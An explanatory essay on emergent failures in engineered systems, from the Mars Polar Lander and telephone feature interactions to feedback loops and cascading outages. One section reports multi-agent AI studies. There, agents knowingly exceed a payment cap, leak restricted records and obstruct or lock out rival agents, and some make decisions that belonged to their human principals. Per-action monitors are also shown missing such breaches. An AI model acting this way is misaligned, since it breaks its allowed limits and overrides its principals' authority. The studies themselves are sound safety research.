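# Emergent behaviour in systems of many components, and limiting interaction as a safety principle

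## Components, interfaces and behaviour of the whole

In engineering, emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that its designers did not derive from the specifications of its components. It can be useful or harmful, and harmful behaviour can appear even when every component works as specified. Engineers mainly respond by limiting how much components can affect one another. They put partitions between components, restrict what can pass between them, and leave enough slack for a disturbance to die out before it spreads. Designers of aircraft and large programs have used versions of this approach for decades, and people building systems from several AI models now face the same choices.

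A component is a part of a system that engineers design, test or replace as a unit. It may be a program, a sensor, a trained model or an AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take actions and respond to their results. An interface is the agreed route by which one component affects another, together with the data or signals allowed on it. Coupling is the degree to which a change or failure in one component affects another. Two components with a clear interface can still be strongly coupled if whatever happens in the first immediately affects the second.

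A system-level property is true or false of the whole system but meaningless for a single component. The computer scientist John Rushby gives an example, which he credits to Black and Koopman, in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. "No collision" is a sensible safety goal for a self-driving car, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator.

A traffic jam shows how a system can have properties that nobody designed. Each driver keeps moving and brakes when the car ahead gets too close. When one driver on a busy road slows a little, each driver behind brakes slightly later and harder, until cars further back come to a stop, even without an accident or roadworks. No driver follows a rule for making jams, yet the jam has a length and a position, which are not properties of any one car's driving.

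### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers disagree about how much such cases show. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau starts with the idea that an emergent property is one that a whole can have but its parts cannot. This is too broad to be very useful, since it includes the shape of a circle, whose points have no shape. That shape follows immediately from the fact that all the points are the same distance from a centre, and properties that can be deduced this easily are called "resultant". Bedau reserves the term "weak emergence" for behaviour that can be derived from the parts and their interactions only by working through those interactions step by step, as a simulation does.

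In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it from the lower level, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. His example of a system with only weak emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update by a fixed rule. Moving patterns called gliders appear on the grid and surprise people who know only the rule, though the rule and the starting state fully determine them. Chalmers defines weak emergence by this surprise, whereas Bedau wants a definition that does not depend on the observer. Bedau finds no role for strong emergence in contemporary science, and the engineering argument does not require it.

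Rushby goes further and treats emergence as relative to the models people have. Traffic jams look mysterious under a model that has no rule about overtaking. If the model includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot pass a slow one and has to brake, jams follow from it and become resultant rather than emergent. More refined models predict even the "phantom" jams that have no visible cause. On this view, weak emergence is largely a name for what current theories cannot yet explain, and Rushby suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance".

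His interest is in what he calls emergent misbehaviour, failures that nobody predicted from the components, their interactions or the design. He traces these to ignorance, which can concern requirements, behaviours or interactions:

- **Requirements.** The designers verify every property they thought to ask for, and the system then violates one they never wrote down, perhaps because it makes sense only in the language of the whole.
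- **Behaviours.** A component does something its users did not know it could do. An off-the-shelf part may have functions that the system never needed, or may fail in a messy way instead of stopping cleanly.
- **Interactions.** Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. In the assembled system, some behaviour of C disturbs the exchange between A and B. P now fails, although A and B are behaving correctly and C still does all that Q requires of it.

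Experts disagree about how far better analysis can cure this ignorance. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) quotes an unpublished paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", because people designed them and know the design. Rushby thinks that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable", since every analysis works on a simplified description of the system. They may disagree less than these quotations suggest, as Rushby also wants more systematic hazard analysis and Leveson says only "usually". Both positions support limiting interaction, because having fewer interactions makes prediction easier where it is feasible and leaves less to go wrong unseen where it is not.

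### Where the principle comes from

Herbert Simon gave the idea its general form in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system complex when it has many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily work out the properties of the whole. He argues that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that they divide into subsystems with strong interactions inside them and weak but not negligible interactions between them.

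Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but temperatures may still differ a good deal between rooms. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

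A table of numbers r<sub>ij</sub> gives the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The number is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small ε. In systems of this form, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature over that time.

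In the short run, weak links between subsystems give people time to react to a disturbance. They also mean that an engineer studying the long-run behaviour of one subsystem can work with a summary of the others. But weak links only delay a disturbance and average it out, so it eventually reaches every subsystem, as heat spreads to every room in a building.

The same paper uses a parable to show how subdivision limits the damage from a disturbance. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about five. Simon estimates that Tempus would then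 take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought such systems were common in nature. He also noted an exception in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that he never absorbed the theory of complex adaptive systems and still relied on near-decomposability in 1996. The objection has some force for engineering wherever components adapt to one another, because a link that was weak at design time may strengthen later.

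Simon described systems he found in the world, but a programmer has to decide where to draw the boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed a rule for doing this, now known as information hiding. His example was a small program that reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts the results alphabetically. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and the modules share the same stored tables. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others and offers them a few functions to call.

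Both designs work, but they differ in how many modules some changes affect. A new input format affects one module in either design, while a new way of packing characters into memory means rewriting every module of the conventional design and only one of the alternative. Parnas wanted each interface "to reveal as little as possible" about the inner workings of its module. He faulted his own design for revealing too much, because it specified the order in which the module for rotations would deliver them. No other module needed that order, and specifying it ruled out some simpler ways of building the system.

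Parnas wanted programs that are quicker to write and easier to change and understand. He did not claim that his modules would stop faults from spreading, and he pointed out that the two designs he compared could produce identical running programs. If they do, the module boundaries help programmers but are not enforced when the program runs, so a faulty module can still overwrite another's memory. Preventing this requires partitioning, which uses hardware and software to stop a fault in one component from affecting others that share its resources.

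The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, made the link to accidents in a theory he published in 1984. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, sorts systems by interactive complexity and coupling. A system is interactively complex when its components interact in unplanned or unseen sequences. Crowded equipment, feedback loops, shared connections and indirect readings add to this complexity. A system is tightly coupled when the links between its components have little slack or delay, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. *Normal Accidents*, a page on the US government patient safety site PSNet, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun.

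Perrow's examples show that complexity and coupling can vary independently. A dam has simple interactions but is tightly coupled, since a failure in one part is easy to understand and hard to isolate. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a mistaken decision. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a connection that an assembly line lacks. Systems that combine high complexity with tight coupling are dangerous because several small failures can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and bring down the system before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable though rare, and argued that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the systems in which they could be catastrophic.

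Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions but reject his pessimism. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity, and that he overlooked remedies such as decoupling that reduce it. They also say that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's example of a dam, a system that is tightly coupled but not interactively complex. They disagree partly because their definition of tight coupling includes having links to many other parts, while Perrow's list of traits is mostly about delay, substitution and slack. The distinction matters for design because removing a link is a different task from slowing one down.

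Leveson argues that safety is a property of the system and not of its parts. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) contrasts safety with reliability, the probability that something meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but asking whether the valve is safe makes no sense without specifying which plant it is in and what surrounds it. Leveson makes the same point in *Safety-III* with the example of a gun. Firing it may be safe in an empty desert but is not in a crowded mall, though the gun is equally reliable in both.

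This claim complicates the case for separation. If safety depends on the relations between components, designers have to decide which interactions to require as well as which to prevent. In one of Leveson's examples, a chemical reactor is safe only if its catalyst valve and water valve stay in the right positions relative to each other, and something has to connect the two valves to enforce that.

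### Why links matter: a count

A system of ten components, each linked to every other, has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to check. Rushby's case of A, B and C shows that a system can pass every check on pairs and still fail, so the 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples matter too.

If the ten components are divided into two groups of five, with all the links kept inside each group and a single link between the groups, each group has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 linked pairs, and the link between them brings the total to 21. The number of triples falls more steeply, from 120 to 28. Each group contains 10, and the other 8 consist of the two components joined by the connecting link plus any one of the remaining eight.

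The advantage grows with size. Twenty fully linked components have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Four groups of five in a row, with one link between each group and the next, have 43 linked pairs, fewer than the original ten components had.

The number of links is only a rough guide to the work of checking a system. IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from a British engineering institution, attributes complexity to the nature of the interactions, not their number. One link that carries free-form instructions may take more work to check than twenty that carry an on/off signal. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from an assurance company, notes that the effect of a component failure depends on the state of the system and its surroundings at the time, so an analyst has to consider each failure in every such state. The count also assumes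 that the diagram shows every link.

### Fewer links, narrower links, more slack

Designers can limit interaction by removing links, by restricting what passes along the links that remain, or by building in slack so that a disturbance takes longer to spread. Air traffic control uses all three. Dulac and colleagues describe how it removes links by dividing the sky into sectors and each flight into phases that mostly do not interact. When an aircraft moves from one sector to the next, a tightly controlled handoff between controllers restricts what passes between them. Ample distance between aircraft provides slack, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

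These measures have different effects, and one cannot always replace another. Splitting ten components into two groups cuts the linked pairs from 45 to 21. Narrowing the links leaves 21 pairs but makes each one easier to check. Slack changes neither the number of pairs nor what passes between them, and it helps only if someone or something uses the extra time to respond. A narrow link can still be tight, as when a single on/off signal stops an engine at once, and a wide link can be loose, as when a colleague is sent a long, detailed report to read next week.

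Dulac and colleagues observe that complex, tightly coupled designs often allow greater functionality and efficiency, but believe that simpler, decoupled ones can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow is less optimistic and expects that redesigning the riskiest systems would make them less efficient.

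## How components that work as specified can fail together

A system can fail even after its engineers have verified every component and every property they required of the assembled design. Two kinds of ignorance on Rushby's list explain how. The engineers may have left out a requirement, or overlooked an interaction that breaks a property they had verified.

### Two routes to failure

On the first route, the missing requirement may be something the system should do or something it must never do. Rushby thinks the designers would have found the failure if they had tried to verify that requirement, so the gap is in the list of requirements rather than in the proofs.

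*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example from email. Bob wants to correspond with Alice anonymously, so he uses a remailer, a service that forwards her messages to his real address without revealing it. He also sets up an automatic reply for his holiday. Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message, and the automatic reply goes directly to her from Bob's real address. Both programs worked as specified, but no requirement on the automatic reply mentioned anonymity.

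The second route is Rushby's case of three components, A, B and C. Engineers prove that A and B running together deliver property P (in Rushby's notation, A∥B ⊢ P), and that A and C running together deliver property Q (A∥C ⊢ Q). When all three run together, however, P no longer follows (A∥B∥C ⊬ P).

Adding a component C can make a result proved about components A and B stop holding, even though in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels a proved conclusion. The proof covers every sequence of events that A and B can produce, but C can introduce others, especially when it fails. The result carries over only if C cannot affect A and B, or can affect them only in ways that the proof's assumptions allow. Rushby gives this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

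### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it descended to Mars. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which oversaw the mission, concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces this to an interaction between the landing legs, their sensors and the software.

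The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or their thrust could tip it over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings from any one leg as a touchdown.

Tests had shown that the movement of a leg as it unfolded could make its sensor signal contact for a moment. The engineers' protection against this was a rule that the software should not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, at first 12 metres and later 40. According to the board, the descent probably went as follows:

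1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs unfold. One sensor gives a false signal that lasts for two readings, and the software stores a touchdown for that leg.
2. The movement dies away and the sensor correctly reads "no contact" again, but nothing clears the stored touchdown.
3. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software checks for sensors stuck in the "contact" position, finds none and marks all three as healthy.
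4. From this point a touchdown can stop the engines. The software finds a stored touchdown from a healthy sensor and stops them.

The lander would then have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres per hour.

A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spans two readings, while one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Between those lengths, the outcome depends on when the signal starts. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber to reproduce conditions on Mars. Each time, one leg gave a false signal of at least 25 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that the fault could destroy the lander, but nobody can confirm that it did, because the lost lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes,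 including loss of control and an unsurvivable landing site.

Neither the sensors nor the software appeared faulty on its own. The board found no electrical fault in the sensors' design that would have stopped them working as expected. The software appears to have met its written requirements, which called for regular readings throughout the descent, a check for stuck sensors when the touchdown function was switched on, and a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from any good sensor. The rule about waiting until the lander was near the ground was in the requirements for the whole system, but engineers left it out of the software requirements. Even the original rule included no explanation of its purpose, which was to exclude false signals.

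Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, so as a precaution the engineers kept the load constant by starting to read the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. If the readings had started at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

Several tests came close to exposing the fault. In June 1997 a leg test showed the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from a review of the touchdown code two weeks later. A year later the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the signals from reaching it. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads, and the software registered a touchdown, but nobody unfolded the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it.

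The fault was discovered during work on the 2001 lander. A test engineer pressed the button that simulates touchdown earlier than intended, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down too soon. The fix was one line of code that clears the stored value.

In Rushby's notation, A is the sensors, B is the touchdown software and C is the mechanism that unfolds the legs. A and B together ensure P, "the engines run until a leg touches the ground", as long as only the ground can trigger a sensor. C broke that assumption by unfolding the legs as intended.

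The board found a similar fault in the lander's radio software. After 24 hours without a command from Earth, the lander was meant to switch to its backup receiver. But the timer restarted each time the lander woke from sleep, and on Mars it would never have stayed awake for 24 hours. Each setting was reasonable on its own, but together they meant the timer could never run out. A later sequence of commands would have made the switch in some cases, and the board did not think this fault caused the loss. Its investigators found the fault only after the lander was lost, by working backwards from possible failures.

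### Telephone features that defeat each other

Telephone engineers have dealt with such problems for decades under the name "feature interaction". A feature is an addition to the basic service, such as voicemail or call waiting, and two features interact when one changes what the other does. Zave stresses that some interactions are helpful, as when a personal directory replaces an incoming caller's number with a name.

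Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, use a well-known example of a harmful interaction between services. User A has outgoing call screening, which blocks calls to a list of numbers that includes C's. User B forwards all calls to C. When A dials B, the screening service checks B's number and allows the call. B's forwarding service sends it on to C, so A is connected to C even though the screening service should have prevented this.

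Engineers can look for such conflicts before the features reach customers. Kolberg and Magill describe each service by the connection a caller is trying to make and the one that results. Forwarding, triggered by B's subscription, turns a call from A to B, written (A, B), into (A, C). Screening, triggered by the caller's subscription, turns a call into a recorded announcement. A program compares two services at a time, trying the ways the same people could fill the roles in both. In one arrangement, forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which screening would block. The program has a rule for this pattern and flags the case for closer study. Five other rules cover patterns such as endless loops and two services that respond to the same call.

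Kolberg and Magill tried this on 12 common services, which form 66 pairs. The pairs produced 1,026 situations once the different roles each user could play were counted, and the program flagged 95 of them, or about 9%. They found no real interactions among the cases it had dismissed. That is encouraging, but they chose familiar services with known interactions, so the test shows less about how well the method would work on new ones. The method also ignores timing and examines only pairs, so it would miss an interaction that needs three services, and 12 services form 220 groups of three.

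Stepien and Logrippo (1995) used a more detailed method in *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS*. They specified call waiting and three-way calling in a formal language, then used a tool that helps trace a system state back to the events that could have produced it. Kolberg and Magill object that such methods often need detailed models, while competing companies may release services with no specification. Kolberg and Magill's simpler descriptions avoid that difficulty, but people still have to decide which flagged cases are faults.

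### The same pattern in AI agents

AI agents can produce the same kind of failure when each has a limited job and nobody checks the combined result. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated customer-service department. One customer raises five complaints over twelve days, and a different agent handles each one: support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent may make one payment of up to $20 to the customer without approval, and a finance agent must approve anything larger. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but five permitted payments can reach $100.

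The agents can search an employee handbook that states the cap and forbids splitting payments to get around it, but no software enforces either rule. Agents can look up past payments, but only as separate entries without a total, and a filter stops them from mentioning the customer's payment history to one another. Looking up the history takes six simulated minutes, and the target for a whole ticket is six to ten. The company judges two of the five agents on customer satisfaction, which larger payments raise. The customer, played by another language model, asks each agent for compensation without mentioning earlier payments.

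Ten models each did six runs. In 47 of the 60 runs (78%), the payments together exceeded the cap, although each was within the $20 limit. The two best models each exceeded the cap in two runs, and five models exceeded it in all six. Under stronger pressure to meet targets, agents paid more and checked the history less often.

The researchers designed the incentives and the customer to bring out the problem, so these figures do not show how often it would occur in real companies. Some agents also knew about the earlier payments when they made their own. In one run, the first three payments had reached $40 when the billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then saw the $50 total and paid $15. Ma and colleagues call this "informed noncompliance". Those two agents broke a written rule, so they were working as specified only in the sense that each payment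 was within its limit.

The researchers also had AI agents diagnose the fault and change the system's controls. When tested with one model, the repaired system stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, but an AI auditor reported other problems in nine of them. This suggests that enforcing one overlooked property does little to ensure that no others were overlooked.

In another of their simulations, an employee's assistant, which can read only a public directory, sends a planning question to a specialist agent that can read confidential records. The request does not state what the employee is allowed to see. The specialist could have asked about this but never did, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. When the researchers changed the system so that it sent the employee's permissions with the request, no restricted information leaked in 20 runs.

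In the customer-service and records simulations, a well-designed system could have met the users' goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which no design could have met every goal. The company told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each instruction was reasonable, but the program could end up in only one language. The agents soon began to treat one another as deliberate opponents and to obstruct each other's work.

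Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each, and sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. In the fourth group, the agents never settled the conflict.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. The more capable models also used force at times. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done before the three agreed on a truce.

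When the agents made a truce, the people who had instructed them did not always get what they had asked for. Many of the agents that made peace asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up their instructions. That is probably better than continuing to fight, but the people who gave the instructions should have made that decision.

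### Are these just specification errors?

A sceptic could say that each of these failures happened because someone left out a requirement, and that the remedy is to write better specifications. One way to test this is to ask what a complete specification would have needed to include.

For Mars Polar Lander, it would have been enough to specify that no reading taken above 40 metres may count towards a touchdown. The engineers had written almost this requirement in one document but failed to carry it over to another, so the sceptic is mostly right here. But only someone who knew both that unfolding the legs disturbed the sensors and that the software stored old readings would have seen why the requirement mattered. The board suspected that the mechanical and software teams had not told each other these facts. A contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees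 in return, would have been a natural place to record them.

The telephone case is harder. One could require that no call from A's phone ever reaches C, but the company supplying B's forwarding service may know nothing of A's screening list. Some combinations don't even have a single correct behaviour to specify. Zave imagines that Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is temporarily working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary, not Alice's. The settings are identical in both situations, so a complete specification would have to include why each person chose them.

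In the customer-service simulation, the handbook already contained the requirement, but the system had no check that added up earlier payments before allowing the next one. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of the usual safeguard for AI agents, which approves or refuses each action separately. A series of approved actions can break an overall policy even if no single step is at fault. In one of the paper's tests, an agent broke a policy on consent this way in 22 of 60 runs.

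A running total would solve the problem with the cap, but the same paper describes policies that no check on a single run can enforce reliably. Suppose an agent may read a customer's medical history for one purpose, but that history must not affect what it tells a third party. A single reply can look harmless even if the history influenced it. Detecting the breach requires comparing two runs that differ only in the medical history to see whether the replies differ too. A complete specification would therefore have to constrain sets of runs, and a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot catch every leak without also raising false alarms.

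The three agents with conflicting instructions needed a rule about whose instruction should take priority. The people who wrote the instructions could not have included such a rule unless they had known about one another.

After a failure, one can usually name the missing statement or check, so the sceptic has a point in hindsight. Finding it beforehand is harder, because it usually concerns one of the system's many combinations of components. Rushby adds that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. A complete specification of such a system would be no easier to check than the system.

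Engineers do not seem to be losing control, however. *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* (Rushby, 2013) points out that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, while the accident rate does not. Methods for newer kinds of system are less settled. *Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, tells developers of autonomous systems to identify and manage unsafe interactions between components, but its entry on how to demonstrate that they have done so reads "To be determined".

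## Feedback loops and cascading failures

A feedback loop forms when one component affects another and the effect comes back to the first. Two components that each settle quickly when tested alone may never settle when connected, because each one's reaction disturbs the other again. Whether they settle depends largely on the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop.

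### Two pricing programs

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. His account is now in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

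Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed the extra 27% so it could buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered.

Neither rule is unstable alone. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath's program stops at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 in each round. A $100 book would pass $1 million in 39 rounds, or less than six weeks at one round a day. Eisen's figures fit this growth closely. The higher price reached $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, and eight more rounds at the same rate give the peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April.

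The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because somebody had noticed. Lowering the price does not change the loop gain, so if both sellers kept their pricing rules, prices would have started climbing again.

A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the price rise. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $200, profnath's price would have settled at $199.66 and neither price would have moved again, because a rise in profnath's price could no longer raise bordeebook's. Either seller could also have stopped the rise by changing its multiplier, but only by abandoning its pricing strategy. To bring the product of the two multipliers below 1, profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21%, or bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.2%.

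### The small-gain condition

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, is a general rule control engineers use for such loops. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If two components are each stable alone and have gains g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>, the loop that joins them is stable whenever g<sub>1</sub> × g<sub>2</sub> is below 1.

A lecture from Lund University, LTH's *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, gives a short proof. Let r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> be the sizes of the outside disturbances that enter at the two components, and e<sub>1</sub> the size of the total signal entering the first. That signal combines the first disturbance with whatever the second component sends back, so

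e<sub>1</sub> ≤ r<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>e<sub>1</sub>.

If g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> is below 1, moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

e<sub>1</sub> ≤ (r<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>).

If the loop gain is below 1, a disturbance of limited size has a limited effect, but the limit may be high. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance at the first component can at most double, but with a loop gain of 0.9 it can grow tenfold. A designer who wants small effects needs a loop gain well below 1.

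The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because it doesn't account for whether the returning signal adds to the disturbance or opposes it. In the pricing loop, a rise always came back as a rise, so the multipliers could bring prices down only if their product was below 1. Many engineered loops subtract the returning signal instead. The Lund lecture gives the example of a component that doubles a steady signal but responds gradually, with a feedback link that subtracts K times its output from its input. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for K below 0.5, but the loop is stable for every K from zero upwards. The equations show that the size of any disturbance falls by about 63% in each unit of time regardless of K, even at K = 50, where the product of the gains is 100. A larger K only makes the disturbance oscillate faster.

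Delay can undo this, because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction. In *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a companion theorem for a class of linear systems. If the amount each component shifts an oscillation in time is expressed as an angle, the loop is guaranteed to be stable when the two angles add up to less than 180° at every frequency, however large the gains are.

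Engineers still have good reason to keep gains small. Chen and colleagues point out that the small-gain condition becomes necessary when the partner is unknown. If an engineer knows only that the partner's gain is at most g<sub>2</sub>, the loop is stable with every such partner only if g<sub>1</sub> is below 1/g<sub>2</sub>. Engineers are often in this position when another company supplies the partner or may replace it later.

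Gains are also easy to combine. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) describes how to check a system of nested loops from the inside outwards. Gains of components in a row multiply, gains of components side by side add up, and a stable loop acts as a single component with a gain of at most 1/(1/g<sub>1</sub> − g<sub>2</sub>). With g<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and g<sub>2</sub> = 1, the inner loop passes the test, but at the next level it must be treated as a component with a gain of 1, twice that of the first component alone. Angles are harder to combine when a loop has three or more components. Ponomarev extends the method to them, but also has to track several other quantities.

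### Loops that need a push

In software, the loop gain often depends on how busy the system is. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. If the client gets no answer within nine seconds, it resends the request, up to three times.

Queueing theory shows that without these retries, any backlog eventually clears, because the server works faster than new requests arrive. When clients did retry, a spike of 20 requests a second that lasted 200 seconds filled the queue, and it was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. A request that joins a queue of 100 waits about ten seconds, so the client has already sent it again by the time the server answers. The server then wastes much of its capacity on duplicates, which keeps the queue long. A load test at the normal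 rate could easily miss this fault, since the loop starts only once the queue is long enough.

In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that would each return to normal alone but, when connected, disturb one another as they recover. These failures do not always look like overload. In one incident at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept oscillating.

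Metastable failures seem to be a regular cause of large outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, and retries helped sustain more than half of them. The same study classed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, as metastable.

### How far a failure spreads

A failure can also spread outwards from one component to the next without coming back. The simplest model of such a cascade is a branching process. Each failed component has links to k others, and each link passes the failure on with probability p. The first failure then causes kp more on average, those cause (kp)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If kp is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

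1 + kp + (kp)<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − kp).

The average number of failures, 1/(1 − kp), has the same form as the small-gain bound, with kp in place of the loop gain. Here k is the number of links per component and p is the probability that a failure spreads along a link. At p = 0.2, a system with four links per component has 5 failures on average, and one with two links has about 1.7.

| Chance that a link passes the failure on | Expected failures with 4 links | Expected failures with 2 links |
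|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.24 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | no limit | 2.5 |

Halving p reduces the average as much as halving the number of links, but having fewer links also reduces the effect of a designer underestimating p. If the true value is 0.24 instead of 0.20, the expected total rises from 5 to 25 with four links, but only from 1.7 to 1.9 with two.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. With four links and p = 0.2, the first failure causes no others in 41% of cases (0.8<sup>4</sup>), so a minority of long cascades accounts for most of the damage. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes cascades as falling into two distinct groups when kp exceeds 1, those that die out early and those that spread through much of the network.

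*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyses 10,942 unplanned power line outages at one North American utility over 14 years. It treats outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, which gives 6,687 cascades, 84% of which never spread beyond the initial outages. On average, 0.28 further outages followed each one, which implies a total of about 1.4 per initial outage. The average number of further outages was 0.55 in weather-related cascades and 0.13 in the others. Some of that difference may not be due to spread, because a storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour.

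The model's main weakness is that it keeps p constant. Using the same utility's data, Dobson (2018, *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*) grouped the outages in each cascade into successive generations and found that the chance of another generation rises as the cascade goes on. His fitted curve implies a chance of about 17% after the first generation, 38% after the second and 52% after the third. In a branching process that starts from one outage, where each outage causes 0.28 more on average, the chance could never exceed 28%. The model therefore underestimates how often a cascade that has already spread becomes very large.

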